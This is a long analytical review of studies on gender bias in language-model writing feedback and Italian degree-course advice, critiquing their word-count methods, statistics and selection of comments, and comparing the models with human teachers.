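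The table gives the main counts. Concreteness is an average rating from 1 to 5. Words for things people can see or touch get higher ratings.

| Measure | Model and type of cue | Male | Female | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" and similar pronouns per 100 words | Llama-3-8B, in-text | 8.54 | 15.78 | |
| "I" and similar pronouns per 100 words | GPT-4o mini, stated | 0.08 | 0.16 | |
| Academic words per 100 words | Llama-3-8B, in-text | 7.95 | 7.7 | |
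| Academic words per 100 words | GPT-4o mini, stated | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.15 |
| Concreteness | Llama-3-8B, in-text | 2.338 | 2.349 | |
| Autonomy-supportive expressions per 100 words | GPT-4o mini, stated | 28 | 27.1 | 25.5 |

Most of these differences are tiny, and Du and colleagues report no significance tests for them. If the 50 comments in each group totaled 10,000 words, Llama-3-8B would have used 795 academic words under male cues and 770 under female ones. That gap of 25 is smaller than the gap of about 40 that chance alone would typically produce. GPT-4o mini would have used "I" or a similar word 8 times for John and 16 times for Emily, but with so few cases this difference could also be chance.

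The difference in "you" is far too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with the advice. In the printed example for an original essay with male words, Llama writes about "the student" in the third person, as if reporting to the teacher. If it did this more often for the original essays and addressed the student directly for the altered ones, feedback on the altered essays would use "you" much more often even if the suggestions were identical. A teacher would notice, because only the comments addressed to the student could be handed over as written, but this would not be a difference in how the model judges the work.

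The choice of comments is a bigger problem. Du and colleagues took them from clusters that were clearly separated on the t-SNE map, focusing on the comments whose embeddings deviated most. Embeddings depend on wording, so comments with distant embeddings are bound to differ in wording. Selecting comments this way could easily turn a slight tendency across 600 comments into a striking contrast between two sets of 50. They also do not say that they kept comments on the same essay together. If John's 50 comments and Emily's 50 concern different essays, the comparison loses the main advantage of a counterfactual pair.

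The reading of the comments has a similar weakness. The researchers looked for linguistic and pedagogical bias in comments from groups that differed by gender, but do not report hiding each comment's group from the readers. A reader who knows that a comment was written for Emily may see an exclamation mark as a sign of bias.

None of this would be hard to fix. Software did the counting, so it could have counted all 600 comments under each prompt. Subtracting John's count from Emily's for each essay would then show whether the differences are consistent across essays.

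### Options for John and instructions for Emily

The most serious claim in the paper is that the models left decisions to John and gave Emily orders. It draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people are better motivated when they feel that they act by choice, are competent and have good relationships with others (Herrera, Lira-Delcore and Lira Luttges, 2025, *Beyond words*). Autonomy-supportive feedback leaves the choice to the student ("you could explore this further"), while controlling feedback gives instructions ("you must explore this further").

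Du and colleagues count both kinds of expression and combine them in a supportiveness score:

S = (autonomy-supportive expressions − controlling expressions) / total words

A 150-word comment with three supportive expressions and one controlling expression scores (3 − 1) / 150, or about 0.013. A positive score means suggestions outnumber orders.

GPT-4o mini's comments contained 28 autonomy-supportive expressions per 100 words for John and 27.1 for Emily, a gap of about 3 per cent. A chart in the paper also shows fewer controlling expressions for John. The unit is hard to believe because more than one word in four would have to express an option, and the comments also contain praise and examples. The list of expressions may be very broad, or the figures may not be per 100 words.

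Alex's figure of 25.5 is harder to reconcile with the claim. GPT-4o mini offered the fewest options to Alex, the student with no stated gender, and Emily's comments are closer to John's than to Alex's. If female cues made feedback more controlling, we would expect Emily's figure to be the lowest. The printed examples are also mixed. Emily is told to "avoid overly complex sentences" and "focus on the errors", which are clearly instructions. But Alex is told to "start by reading it out loud", and even John's "think about" is grammatically an order.

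Counting phrases also misses much of what makes feedback controlling. According to *Is the practice of autonomy support the missing element in teacher training*, controlling teachers use commands and "you must", but they also apply time pressure, use rewards and punishments, compare students with one another, and offer no choices or reasons. A count would treat "You could rewrite this paragraph, if you want to keep up with the others" as supportive, even though it puts more pressure on the student than "You must rewrite it, because a reader cannot tell who is speaking", which gives a reason.

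It is unclear how much the phrasing matters to the reader. In *Identifying the Most Autonomy-Supportive Message Frame in Digital Health Communication*, Smit, Zeidler and colleagues (2019) tested almost exactly this contrast on 525 Dutch adults in an online programme about eating vegetables. Some participants read "you could try to bring snack vegetables to work" and others "you must bring snack vegetables to work!", with the same difference in tone throughout. The wording did not significantly affect how much the programme seemed to support their autonomy, how relevant they found it or how they rated it. Letting participants choose which plans to make did improve their ratings.

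Students do notice larger changes of tone. Herrera and colleagues gave 126 university students in Lima one of two versions of a syllabus. On a scale of perceived autonomy, the supportive version averaged 5.22 and the controlling one 2.79, a very large effect (d = 2.12). But the two versions differed in nearly every sentence, and the controlling one included penalties for missed exams and office hours only by appointment. The result is therefore little evidence of whether students would notice a 3 per cent gap in the number of optional phrases.

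Even when people notice the difference, they may not perform any better. St. Germain, McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition*, taught 156 students to stack cups at speed. Half heard recorded instructions such as "You are free to begin when you wish", and the other half heard "do what I tell you to do". The first group felt more autonomous, but stacked no faster that day or the next and felt no more competent or motivated. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, and stacking cups is very different from revising an essay.

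Du and colleagues cite two studies for their measure, and St. Germain and colleagues also criticise one of them, a 2014 experiment in which people learned a modified cricket bowl. Supportive wording seemed to help, but each group had only 16 people. Only the supportive instructions compared the movement to a windmill, and that kind of analogy can by itself help people learn.

The other study, *A Bias Toward Kindness Goals in Performance Feedback to Women (vs. Men)* (Jampol, Rattan and Wolf, 2023), found that people put more weight on being kind when they criticise a woman's work than when they criticise a man's. A model that had learned this habit from human writing would be warmer to Emily, which fits the exclamation marks and the praise, but the finding gives no particular reason to expect more commands. Tan and colleagues, who compared feedback word by word, likewise found more "you" and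 "I" for female students, but they also found more "consider" and "may", which don't sound controlling.

Du and colleagues conclude that the models might steer students they take for boys towards independence and critical argument, and students they take for girls towards diligence, compliance and correct mechanics. The examples reasonably support the claim that comments are warmer and more personal under female cues, at least in these two models. The evidence for compliance is much weaker, because it rests on a small difference in one model's selected comments, and the paper does not count how often the feedback dealt with argument or with grammar. These data do not show a large effect on girls' independence, though one is possible.

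### Which kind of cue has the larger effect

In their results, Du and colleagues describe the bias from stated cues as minor compared with the bias from in-text cues. In their discussion, however, they write that stated cues had the larger effect sizes.

The effect of stating the student's gender depends heavily on the model, while gendered words in the text have a more consistent effect. Swapping male words for female ones had a small effect on all six models, but stating the gender changed the comments of only three. Compared with the in-text excess, the excess from stating the gender was nearly twice as large for GPT-4o mini, about four times as large for Llama-3-8B, and slightly smaller for GPT-5 mini. Averaged over all six models, the excess is almost identical for the two kinds of cue, at about 0.0088.

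The comparison is rough because the in-text figures come from 300 essays with male words, while the stated-cue figures come from all 600. A fairer comparison would require recalculating the stated-cue results for those 300 essays. Name greetings and echoed pronouns may also inflate the two effects by different amounts.

The more useful difference for a teacher is that stated cues are easier to avoid. Du and colleagues write that practitioners cannot mitigate the models' bias, even with careful use. That seems too pessimistic for stated cues, since a teacher can leave the name, the pronoun and the type of school out of the prompt. Removing the gendered words from a student's essay is much harder, and would sometimes change what the student wrote about.

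## Which words change when feedback is written for a female student

Du and colleagues changed the name, pronoun and school together and read a selection of comments for differences, while Tan and colleagues changed one sentence and compared the words in all the feedback. Tan and colleagues used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, usually aged 13 or 14, from the public PERSUADE collection. Half are letters to a principal about whether the school should require community service. The other half argue that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform and was not made by aliens.

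Two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) and two Meta models (Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B) each commented on every essay 13 times. The baseline prompt gave no information about the student. The other 12 each added a description, such as "The student is female", "The student is male", or a sentence about race, achievement, motivation, language or disability. The gender comparison uses 7,200 of the resulting 31,200 sets of comments. The models are not recent, and Sparks (2026) points out in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* that the study left out the newest ones even at the time.

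Stating the gender in the prompt avoids the problems of swapped words, but this prompt asks for feedback that will "best address the student's needs" and reveals only that the student is female. A model that treats her gender as a clue to her needs is arguably following its instructions.

### Comparing two sets of words

Ranking words by the ratio of their counts in the two sets of feedback can identify distinctive words, but it works badly for rare ones. A word that appears three times in one set and never in the other has an infinite ratio, even if it appeared there by chance.

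Tan and colleagues used a method that avoids this, which the textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* explains in detail. It starts by adding some imaginary occurrences of the word to both counts, in proportion to how common the word is overall. These additions are called the prior. They pull the two sets towards each other, so the method assumes no difference until there is enough text to show one. It then compares the odds of the word in the two sets:

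δ = log[(f₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − f₁ − a)] − log[(f₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − f₂ − a)]

Here f₁ is the number of times the word appears in the feedback for female students, and n₁ is the total number of words in that feedback. The corresponding counts for male students are f₂ and n₂. The prior adds *a* occurrences of this word and A words in total. If the word is equally common in both sets, δ is 0.

The last step divides δ by its standard error, which measures how much δ would typically vary by chance:

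z = δ / √[1/(f₁ + a) + 1/(f₂ + a)]

Suppose the models wrote 10,000 words of feedback for female students and 10,000 for male students. Tan and colleagues based their prior on both sets pooled together. In this invented example, the pool is scaled to a tenth of its size, so the prior adds 2,000 words to each set. If "love" appears 40 times for female students and 20 times for male students, the prior adds 6 to each count. The odds of "love" are then 46 to 11,954 for female students and 26 to 11,974 for male students. The natural log of the ratio of these odds, δ, is 0.57. The table adds two more words to the example.

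| Word (invented counts) | Female | Male | δ | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| consider | 340 | 260 | 0.23 | 0.075 | 3.07 |
| love | 40 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.245 | 2.33 |
| wonderful | 3 | 0 | 2.40 | 1.907 | 1.26 |

"Wonderful" has by far the largest δ but the smallest z, because three occurrences are weak evidence. "Consider" has the largest z although it is only 31 per cent more common for female students, because a difference of 80 in several hundred occurrences is hard to attribute to chance. The study's cut-off, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96, corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. If the prior gave full weight to the pool of 20,000 words, the z for "love" would drop to 1.49, below the cut-off.

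Tan and colleagues ran this comparison separately for each model and kept words that passed the cut-off and appeared at least 30 times. They then removed very common words, topic words such as "alien" and "principal", and words that passed for only one model. After merging near-synonyms, they ranked the remaining words by z and took the top 20.

They adapted the procedure from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), which asked models to describe imaginary people, such as an Asian woman, and looked for the words that set these descriptions apart from those of men and of white people. "Marked" is a term from linguistics. People tend to mention a marked group explicitly and treat the unmarked group as the default, as when English speakers use "man" for people in general. Cheng and colleagues did not start with a fixed list of stereotypes. This helped because many of the stereotypes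 they found were flattering words, which a list of insults would have missed.

### More "love" and less "data"

The table groups most of the words on the two lists by their rough purpose in feedback.

| Purpose | More often for female students | More often for male students |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the student | you, I, we, our | |
| Introducing a suggestion | consider, may, instead | try |
| Praise and feeling | love, wonderful, appreciate, feel, empathy | good, interesting |
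| Conduct | respectful, mindful, responsibility | |
| Evidence and argument | opinion | specific, explain, example, detail, data, claim, support |
| Correction | tone | proofread, informal, contradict |

In feedback for a female student, Llama-3.1 8B wrote, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" GPT-3.5 suggested writing about how community service can "benefit girls like us", although it had been prompted to act as a teacher. A typical comment for a male student, from GPT-4o, was "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article to support this claim." Tan and colleagues chose the excerpts because they contain words from the lists, so they illustrate how the models used those words but are little evidence of how common such comments were.

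Tan and colleagues conclude that the models gave female students more praise and less constructive criticism. The word lists only partly support this. "Good" and "interesting" are also praise, and both were more common for male students, so the models gave female students different praise but not necessarily more of it. "Consider" tops the list for female students, but it usually introduces a criticism, as in "consider adding an example". The shortage of words such as "specific", "explain" and "data" is better evidence, since teachers use these words when they want a stronger argument.

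Five of the words that female students got less often ("try", "good", "explain", "proofread" and "support") appeared more often in feedback for students described as low achievers. Two words that female students got more often, "consider" and "tone", are typical of feedback for high achievers. In this respect, the models wrote to female students somewhat as they wrote to high achievers. But "love", "you", "we" and "our" also appeared more often in feedback for students described as unmotivated, whom the models tended to encourage.

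The word lists do not support Du and colleagues' worry that models steer girls towards correct mechanics. "Proofread" was more common in feedback for male students, and neither "grammar" nor "spelling" was on the female list. Finding out whether girls got less criticism would require counting the criticisms. Readers could mark each comment as praise or criticism, and note whether it dealt with ideas, evidence or wording, without knowing which prompt had produced it.

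### A difference of about one word in a hundred

To measure the size of the shift, Tan and colleagues calculated what share of the feedback consists of words from the list:

concentration = 100 × (words on the list) / (all words, except very common words and topic words)

If 9 of the 150 remaining words in a set of comments are on the female list, the concentration is 6 per cent. The researchers then estimated how much each description changes this concentration, adjusting for the essay's score, the student's real characteristics, the assignment and the model.

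With no description, 6.08 per cent of the words were on the female list. Adding "The student is female" raised the share by 0.575 percentage points, and "The student is male" lowered it by 0.351 points. The gap between the two is 0.93 points, or roughly one word in a hundred. (In the published table, the 0.575 has one star for significance and the −0.351 has three, although both have a standard error of 0.089. The single star is presumably a misprint, because 0.575 is more than six times its standard error.)

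Feedback written without a description of the student was closer to the male version than to the female one. Adding "The student is male" still changed the wording a little, which suggests that male was not purely the default.

Every other description had a larger effect. The table shows them all, each measured with its own list of 20 words.

| Description (contrast) | Baseline share | Change with description, in points | Change with contrast, in points |
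|---|---|---|---|
| Female (male) | 6.1% | +0.58 | −0.35 |
| Asian (White) | 2.4% | +1.44 | +0.32 |
| Black (White) | 1.0% | +1.87 | +0.35 |
| Hispanic (White) | 1.7% | +2.01 | +0.31 |
| Low achievement (high) | 10.6% | +2.37 | −4.25 |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.33 | |
| English language learner | 4.9% | +3.83 | |
| Unmotivated (motivated) | 5.8% | +4.26 | +0.96 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some lists contain more everyday feedback words than others. But the gender effect is also the smallest in relative terms. The share of words from each label's list rose by 9 per cent for "female", 73 per cent for "unmotivated" and 180 per cent for "Black".

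The prompt's description of a student often affected the choice of words in the feedback about ten times as much as the student's real characteristics or the essay itself did.

Tan and colleagues call the female pattern a pedagogy of "emotional connection", but much of the 0.93 points could come from changes that few people would call emotional, such as "Consider adding" replacing "Try adding". The measure adds up all 20 words, and "consider" and "you" are probably far more common in writing feedback than "love". Reporting the change for each word separately would show how much of the effect comes from affectionate words.

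### Choosing and counting words in the same feedback

The concentration figures for gender are probably too high. Tan and colleagues listed words that were more common in the feedback for female students, then counted those words in the same feedback. If a word made the list partly by chance, the same chance excess also inflates its count.

If a model is equally likely to use each of 1,000 words for either gender, about 50 will still pass the cut-off by chance, half of them as "female" words. Counting those 25 words in the same feedback would show that female students get more of them, even though the description had no effect.

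Requiring a word to pass for more than one model removes most such flukes. If the four models' chance variations are independent, only about 4 in 1,000 words that are equally common in both sets of feedback would pass as "female" for at least two models. So most of the 20 words probably do differ, but choosing those with the highest z-scores still favours words whose difference came out large by chance. This bias matters more for gender than for motivation because the gender effects are smaller, so chance makes up a larger part of them.

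The cut-off may also be too lenient. The formula for z is based on each word being an independent draw, but a comment that contains "we" once is likely to contain it again, so chance differences between two sets of feedback are larger than the formula predicts. Tan and colleagues could measure this with a re-run baseline, sending the prompt without a description twice for all 600 essays and counting how many words pass the cut-off between the two runs.

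A standard remedy for the selection problem is to split the data. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends dividing the texts at random, then using one part to decide what to measure and the other to estimate the effect. For this study, that would mean compiling the list from the feedback on 300 essays and measuring the concentration in the feedback on the other 300. This would need no new feedback, and any drop from 0.93 points would show how much of the effect was due to selection. Cheng and colleagues checked their own word lists in a similar way. They trained a program on 80 per cent of the descriptions to tell groups apart and tested it on the rest, where it was right 96 per cent of the time for GPT-4. The same test on essay feedback would show how often a program could guess the student's stated gender from the comments.

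### First names and essay topics

Tan and colleagues ran one test that largely avoids the selection problem. They generated new feedback from prompts that contained a name, such as Emily, Lakisha or Juan, but no description of the student. Then they counted how often words from the existing lists appeared in the feedback.

The effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. Feedback for students with Black names used more words from the Black list. Feedback for students whose names were not male used slightly more words from the lists for learning disabilities and for unmotivated students, though this result may not hold up. The reported effects do not include an increase in words from the female list for students with female names.

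A name may be a weaker cue than a plain statement. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that models describing themselves as a member of some group gave fewer stereotyped descriptions when the group was signalled with a name or through an interview format than when it was stated. That result concerns race, however, and the weak effect of names in the essay study could also mean that selection had inflated the original effect. Measuring the concentration in new feedback written when the student's gender is stated would separate the two explanations.

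The lists also depend on what the students wrote about. Tan and colleagues compiled a separate list for each of the two assignments. For descriptions of learning needs and motivation, 63 to 72 per cent of the top words matched, but for race and gender only 24 to 38 per cent did, or roughly 5 to 8 words out of 20. Many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms, so the true similarity is somewhat higher. The researchers considered the lists similar enough to combine.

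Combining the two assignments could make the gender comparison misleading. A teacher has little reason to mention empathy or responsibility in feedback on an essay about a hill on Mars, but plenty in feedback on a letter about community service. The words "article" and "data", which were more common for male students, probably come mostly from feedback on the Mars essays, since that assignment required students to use an article as evidence. The warmer, more moral vocabulary for girls may therefore largely reflect the community service assignment. A stricter test would compile the word list from one assignment and measure it on the other.

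Tan and colleagues also checked whether 600 essays were enough to detect differences between these sets of feedback. With all 600, every word in the top 20 was statistically significant, so the sample was large enough. The check doesn't show that the same words would rank highest in feedback on a lab report or a book review.

### Human teachers

Tan and colleagues link their results to two habits that psychologists have found in human teachers. Positive feedback bias is the tendency to give minority students more praise and less criticism than other students would get for the same work. Feedback withholding is the tendency to hold back serious criticism of minority students' work for fear of appearing racist. The two overlap, but a teacher can withhold criticism without adding praise.

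The evidence here concerns race more than gender. In one randomised experiment, *Same Idea, Shifting Standards*, teachers may have given Black students more positive and substantive affirmation than White students for the same solution to a maths problem. The closest parallel for gender comes from Jampol and colleagues, who found that people put more weight on kindness when criticising women's work than men's.

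But teachers aren't always softer on girls. *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?* (Pedro, 2026) describes a study in which Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, Ian Thacker and Joseph Cimpian asked 963 American teachers to write feedback on students' mathematics. The work was always the same, but the photograph next to it showed students of different genders and races. This part of the design resembles a counterfactual pair, with the photograph as a stated cue. The study also varied the teachers' instructions, much as a test might change a model's prompt. One group gave specific feedback as they normally would, while a second, randomly chosen group had to stress their high standards and make clear that the student could meet them.

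The instruction had some of the intended effect. The share of feedback that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses rose from 26.4 to 38.6 per cent. But teachers also commented more often on the students themselves. Positive remarks about mathematical ability rose from 2.1 to 8.1 per cent, and negative ones from 0.5 to 2.7 per cent. Negative remarks about ability became more common for both Black and White girls. Negative remarks about effort rose from 0.5 to 2.8 per cent overall, and the increase was significant for every group except White boys.

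Such small percentages are based on few comments, and the result for White boys needs to be interpreted with particular care. An increase can be statistically significant in three groups and not in a fourth even if the true increase is the same in all of them, so the groups have to be compared directly. The researchers did not study how students reacted to the feedback.

Copur-Gencturk had found a related pattern in a 2019 study. According to the University of Southern California, teachers in that study rated boys' and girls' work equally but assumed that the girls had less mathematical ability. Equal grades can therefore hide unequal judgements of the students, which is another reason not to read too much into the equal grades that GPT-4.5 gave men and women in Vienna.

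The models' feedback was more affectionate towards girls, while the teachers who had to express high expectations more often questioned girls' ability. The school subject may explain this difference, because the stereotype that girls are weak at mathematics has no obvious equivalent for persuasive writing. The studies also measured feedback differently, one by counting words and the other by classifying comments. A fair comparison would require teachers to comment on the same essays as the models, with the same descriptions of the students.

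### When adapting feedback is legitimate

Some people would defend warmer feedback. The Hechinger Report notes that many educators favour culturally responsive teaching, which takes students' identities and experiences into account, and that encouragement can build confidence. Students often want it too. Ramirez (2026) asked college students to rate what an instructor might say after a disappointing exam grade, and they rated affirming replies as the most effective and practical solutions as the least. However, the students were judging imaginary situations, and a student may prefer a comment that does little to improve the next essay.

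*Low expectations don't always sound like low expectations* (Pedro, 2026) describes a recent review in which Eddie Brummelman and colleagues argue that praise, help and consolation can unintentionally signal that a teacher expects little. The review proposes a theory about children from poorer families and does not test whether girls who read "I love your confidence" take it as a sign of low expectations.

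The more serious objection is that some students may miss out on criticism they need. After hearing about the results, Tanya Baker of the National Writing Project told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. The concern is weaker for girls because the measured difference is much smaller and nobody has counted the criticisms in their feedback.

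*The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes knowing a student from knowing only a label. A teacher who leads with encouragement may know that this student gives up easily. A model told only that the student is female leads with encouragement for every girl, including those who would rather hear what is wrong with their argument. Lena Phalen, one of Tan's co-authors, told Sparks that teachers have "discernment" that language models lack. The teachers who saw only a photograph showed little of it, but they had never met the students, so they were in much the same position as the model.

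This argument still allows for some personal information. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, leaves out students' backgrounds and gives the program her rubric and a goal. She might explain, for example, that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should work up to four or five. This bears directly on what the student should do next. "English language learner" is cruder, but it may still help a model choose simpler words for its explanations. "Female" gives almost no information about what a student needs to improve, especially when the model already has her essay.

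Omitting all descriptions of the student does not make the feedback neutral. At baseline, more than one word in ten still came from the list for low achievers, and Tan told The Hechinger Report that the ordinary feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections. Tan and colleagues write that adapting to students is "not inherently undesirable" and may be better than pedagogical "blindness", provided developers make the approach explicit and answer for it. Most platforms disclose neither their prompts nor their teaching priorities.

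Disclosure would work well for rules a developer wrote deliberately, such as using shorter sentences for language learners, because teachers could read them and object. The shift towards "love" and away from "data" is harder to disclose because nobody wrote it into the prompt. A developer would first have to run a comparison like this one on its own product. It would also need a reason for giving girls less feedback about evidence, and Tan and colleagues don't offer one.

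## Changing one letter in Italian requests for study advice

Italian students who ask a chatbot for help usually reveal their gender in the question, because most adjectives need a masculine or feminine ending, as with "indeciso" and "indecisa". An English speaker of either gender writes "I am undecided". An Italian can avoid this with a phrase such as "non so da dove iniziare" ("I don't know where to start"), but that takes some thought.

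*Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these forms change which degree courses a model recommends. The models advised on what to study and did not comment on anyone's work, so the study is not direct evidence about essay feedback. Its advantage is that each degree course belongs to a known field, so researchers can count the fields, much as *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) counts the occupations in career essays. Du and colleagues had to compare embeddings instead.

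Many students now use chatbots for this kind of decision. *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026), a survey by the American education company EAB, found that 46 per cent of students used AI in their college search, up from 26 per cent in spring 2025. UCAS, which handles British university applications, found that 48 per cent of the AI users it surveyed had used it to explore higher education, but only 10 per cent trusted it with important decisions. Italian figures are about studying rather than choosing a course. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Towards the A-levels with AI* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of final-year students get help from a chatbot every day.

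### The requests

In the basic request, someone who has to choose a degree course and doesn't know where to start asks for a list of five Italian courses, without mentioning grades or interests. Benedetto and colleagues wrote versions with masculine, feminine and neutral forms, plus a baseline with no gendered description of the student. The neutral forms replace the ending with an asterisk ("indecis*") or a schwa, a phonetic symbol that some Italians use as a gender-inclusive ending.

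Only some of these versions differ by a single letter, as "indeciso" and "indecisa" do. "Uno studente" and "una studentessa" differ by more, and "mia figlia" is as explicit about gender as "my daughter". Benedetto and colleagues pool prompts that have a gendered noun, a gendered adjective or both, so the effect of the single letter alone is unknown.

They wrote the requests from three perspectives (I am a student, you are a student, my son or daughter) and ran them at temperatures of 0.0, 0.3 and 0.6. Each prompt without a name went in ten times at each temperature, and each prompt with one of 20 common first names went in three times. The total is

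(13 × 10 + 10 × 20 × 3) × 3 × 3 = 6,570

Each perspective has 13 prompts without names and 10 prompts for each of the 20 names. The last two factors in the formula are the numbers of perspectives and temperatures. The formula doesn't include the number of models, so 6,570 must be the number of requests per model, or about 72,000 for all eleven. Five of the models came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google, in versions from 2024 and 2025.

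Without names, the study has only nine different wordings for the masculine form and nine for the feminine, so it is less varied than its large total suggests. Ten runs of one wording show how stable the answer is, but not whether a student who phrased the question differently would get the same advice. This is especially true at a temperature of 0.0, where a model gives almost the same answer every time.

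### Scoring a list of courses

Benedetto and colleagues assigned each recommended course to one of the 14 sectors that the Italian education ministry uses to classify degrees. The ministry counts seven of these, but not medicine, as STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics): mathematics and computer science, physics, chemistry, earth science, biology, civil engineering and architecture, and industrial and information engineering.

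A STEM course earns 5 points in first place, 4 in second, and so on down to 1 in fifth:

STEM score = 5s₁ + 4s₂ + 3s₃ + 2s₄ + 1s₅

Each s is 1 if the course in that place is a STEM course and 0 otherwise, so the score runs from 0 to 15. The weights reflect the assumption that students pay more attention to the top of a list.

The table shows scores for two lists that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced at a temperature of 0.0, one for "uno studente" who is "indeciso" and one for "una studentessa" who is "indecisa".

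| Place | Masculine request | Points | Feminine request | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer engineering | 5 | Computer engineering | 5 |
| 2 | Economics and management | 0 | Economics and management | 0 |
| 3 | Medicine and surgery | 0 | Nursing | 0 |
| 4 | Communication science | 0 | Linguistic mediation | 0 |
| 5 | Biotechnology | 1 | Psychology | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | | 5 |

The masculine total assumes that biotechnology counts as biology. If it doesn't, both lists score 5.

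Three of the five courses differ, but the scores are almost the same. The most striking change, from medicine to nursing, does not affect the score because neither counts as STEM. Counting sectors would not reveal it either, since both presumably belong to the medical sciences. A low STEM distance can therefore hide a stereotype that is obvious from reading the two lists. One pair of lists does not show how often this happens, but the researchers published all the responses, so anyone could count the cases.

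### How far the scores moved

Benedetto and colleagues compared whole sets of scores using the earth mover's distance, which treats two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. If two sets were identical except that every score in one was 2 points lower, the distance would be 2.

For prompts without names, the distance between masculine and feminine forms was 1.20. The distances among masculine, neutral and baseline prompts were at most 0.36. About 7 per cent of the lists for feminine forms scored 0 or 1, while the lowest scores in the other groups were typically around 4.

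A shift of 1.20 points is slightly larger than the effect of moving an engineering course from first place to second. The lists that scored 0 or 1 account for only part of the shift. If they would otherwise have scored 8, they would contribute about 0.5 points, and the rest would have to come from smaller changes in other lists.

The masculine prompts gave results much closer to the baseline than the feminine ones (0.36 against 0.86). Tan and colleagues found the same tendency in essay feedback, where comments written without a description of the student were closer to those written for a student described as male. One possible reason in Italian is that the masculine is also the general form, so "uno studente" can mean any student.

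Benedetto and colleagues call the differences significant but report no significance tests. They could run a simple one on their existing data. Eleven models and nine wordings make 99 counterfactual pairs, and if the gendered forms had no effect, the feminine version should have the lower average score in about half of them. They also write that they cannot firmly attribute causality. They could more firmly attribute the differences to the wording, since the requests are otherwise identical, but they are right that they cannot firmly say what inside the models produces the effect.

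### Asking for advice and playing a student

The pooled figure of 1.20 hides a very large difference between the three perspectives. The table shows the distances between STEM scores for prompts without names.

| Perspective | Masculine and feminine | Masculine and baseline | Feminine and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person ("I am a student") | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Second person ("You are a student") | 2.62 | 0.26 | 2.36 |
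| Third person ("My son/daughter") | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| All three pooled | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The second-person prompts, which account for about 70 per cent of the pooled distance, tell the model that it is a student and end with "Which Italian degree courses are you considering?" instead of asking for advice. A model playing a young Italian woman may name the courses that such women tend to consider. Women are underrepresented in Italian STEM degrees, so a list with less engineering could describe them fairly, even though it would be poor advice for any one of them.

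Benedetto and colleagues read this result differently. They argue that developers have partly trained the bias out of ordinary requests, but that the underlying associations remain in the model and reappear when the framing changes. Both readings may be right. The second-person result is important to anyone who uses models to simulate students, but the first-person figure is the relevant one for a student who wants advice. An engineering course dropping one place in every second list would produce a distance of 0.50.

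The feminine forms probably lowered the scores from all three perspectives. The average of the three distances is 1.23, almost the same as the pooled distance of 1.20. If the forms had raised the scores from one perspective and lowered them from another, the shifts would have partly cancelled out when the scores were pooled.

The third-person baseline begins "Una persona" ("a person"), and "persona" is a feminine noun even when the person is a man. In the prompts that add only an adjective, "indecisa" is therefore the normal form for anyone, and "indeciso" reads like a mistake. This may help explain why the feminine lists are closer to the baseline than the masculine ones only in the third person.

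### Fields outside STEM

A second analysis describes each list with 14 numbers, one for each sector. It then reduces them to two axes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most. The first axis captures almost 40 per cent of the variation and depends most on engineering and on political and social sciences.

The first-person lists for masculine and feminine forms are 1.05 apart on this axis, compared with 0.16 for the masculine and baseline lists. Students who ask for themselves seem to get a different mix of fields depending on the gendered form they use, even though the STEM score changes little. In almost every model, political and social sciences ranked 0.5 to 2 points higher for feminine forms than for masculine ones, on a scale where 5 means first place every time.

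On the first axis, the first-person lists for neutral spellings were closer to the feminine lists (a distance of 0.22) than to the masculine ones (0.84), though on the STEM score they were slightly closer to the masculine lists. A student who writes "indecis*" to keep gender out of the request may therefore get a mix of fields closer to the one a girl gets. The asterisk is also a clue about the student, because people who use it may differ in age or politics from those who don't. Leaving out the adjective produces a list close to the masculine one.

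Feminine forms also produced a wider range of lists, and Benedetto and colleagues conclude that the models narrow what male students see. Some of this variety may come from pooling the first-person and second-person feminine lists, which are very different. But if the finding holds for ordinary requests, it is not obvious who gets the worse advice, because an undecided student may benefit from a wider choice.

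Public bodies, foundations and companies in Italy have run guidance programmes, scholarships and campaigns to interest girls in science and technology for at least a decade, according to the Tuscan research institute IRPET (2026). Advice that ranks engineering lower for girls is a concern because it works against these efforts, if only slightly. Human advice may have the same effect. Lekfuangfu and Lordan (2026), in *Stephen versus Stephanie?*, found that British students aged 15 and 16 recommended different degrees and careers to a fictitious peer depending on the peer's gender. Benedetto and colleagues did not compare the models with human advisers.

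When an undecided student asks what to study, there is no single right answer to compare a model's suggestions with. A German study, *Mind the Gap* by Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, avoids this problem by having models suggest official occupation codes for job titles such as "Autor" and "Autorin", a male and a female author. Although the occupation is the same, the top five suggestions differed for 54 to 82 per cent of the gendered titles, depending on the model.

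### What "up to 76 per cent" means

Adding first names increased the differences. Benedetto and colleagues used the ten most common names for newborn girls and the ten most common for boys, such as Sofia and Leonardo. They divided the distance without names by the distance with names.

| Measure | Without names | With names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM score | 1.20 | 1.73 | 69% |
| First axis | 1.54 | 2.03 | 76% |
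| Second axis | 0.56 | 0.92 | 61% |

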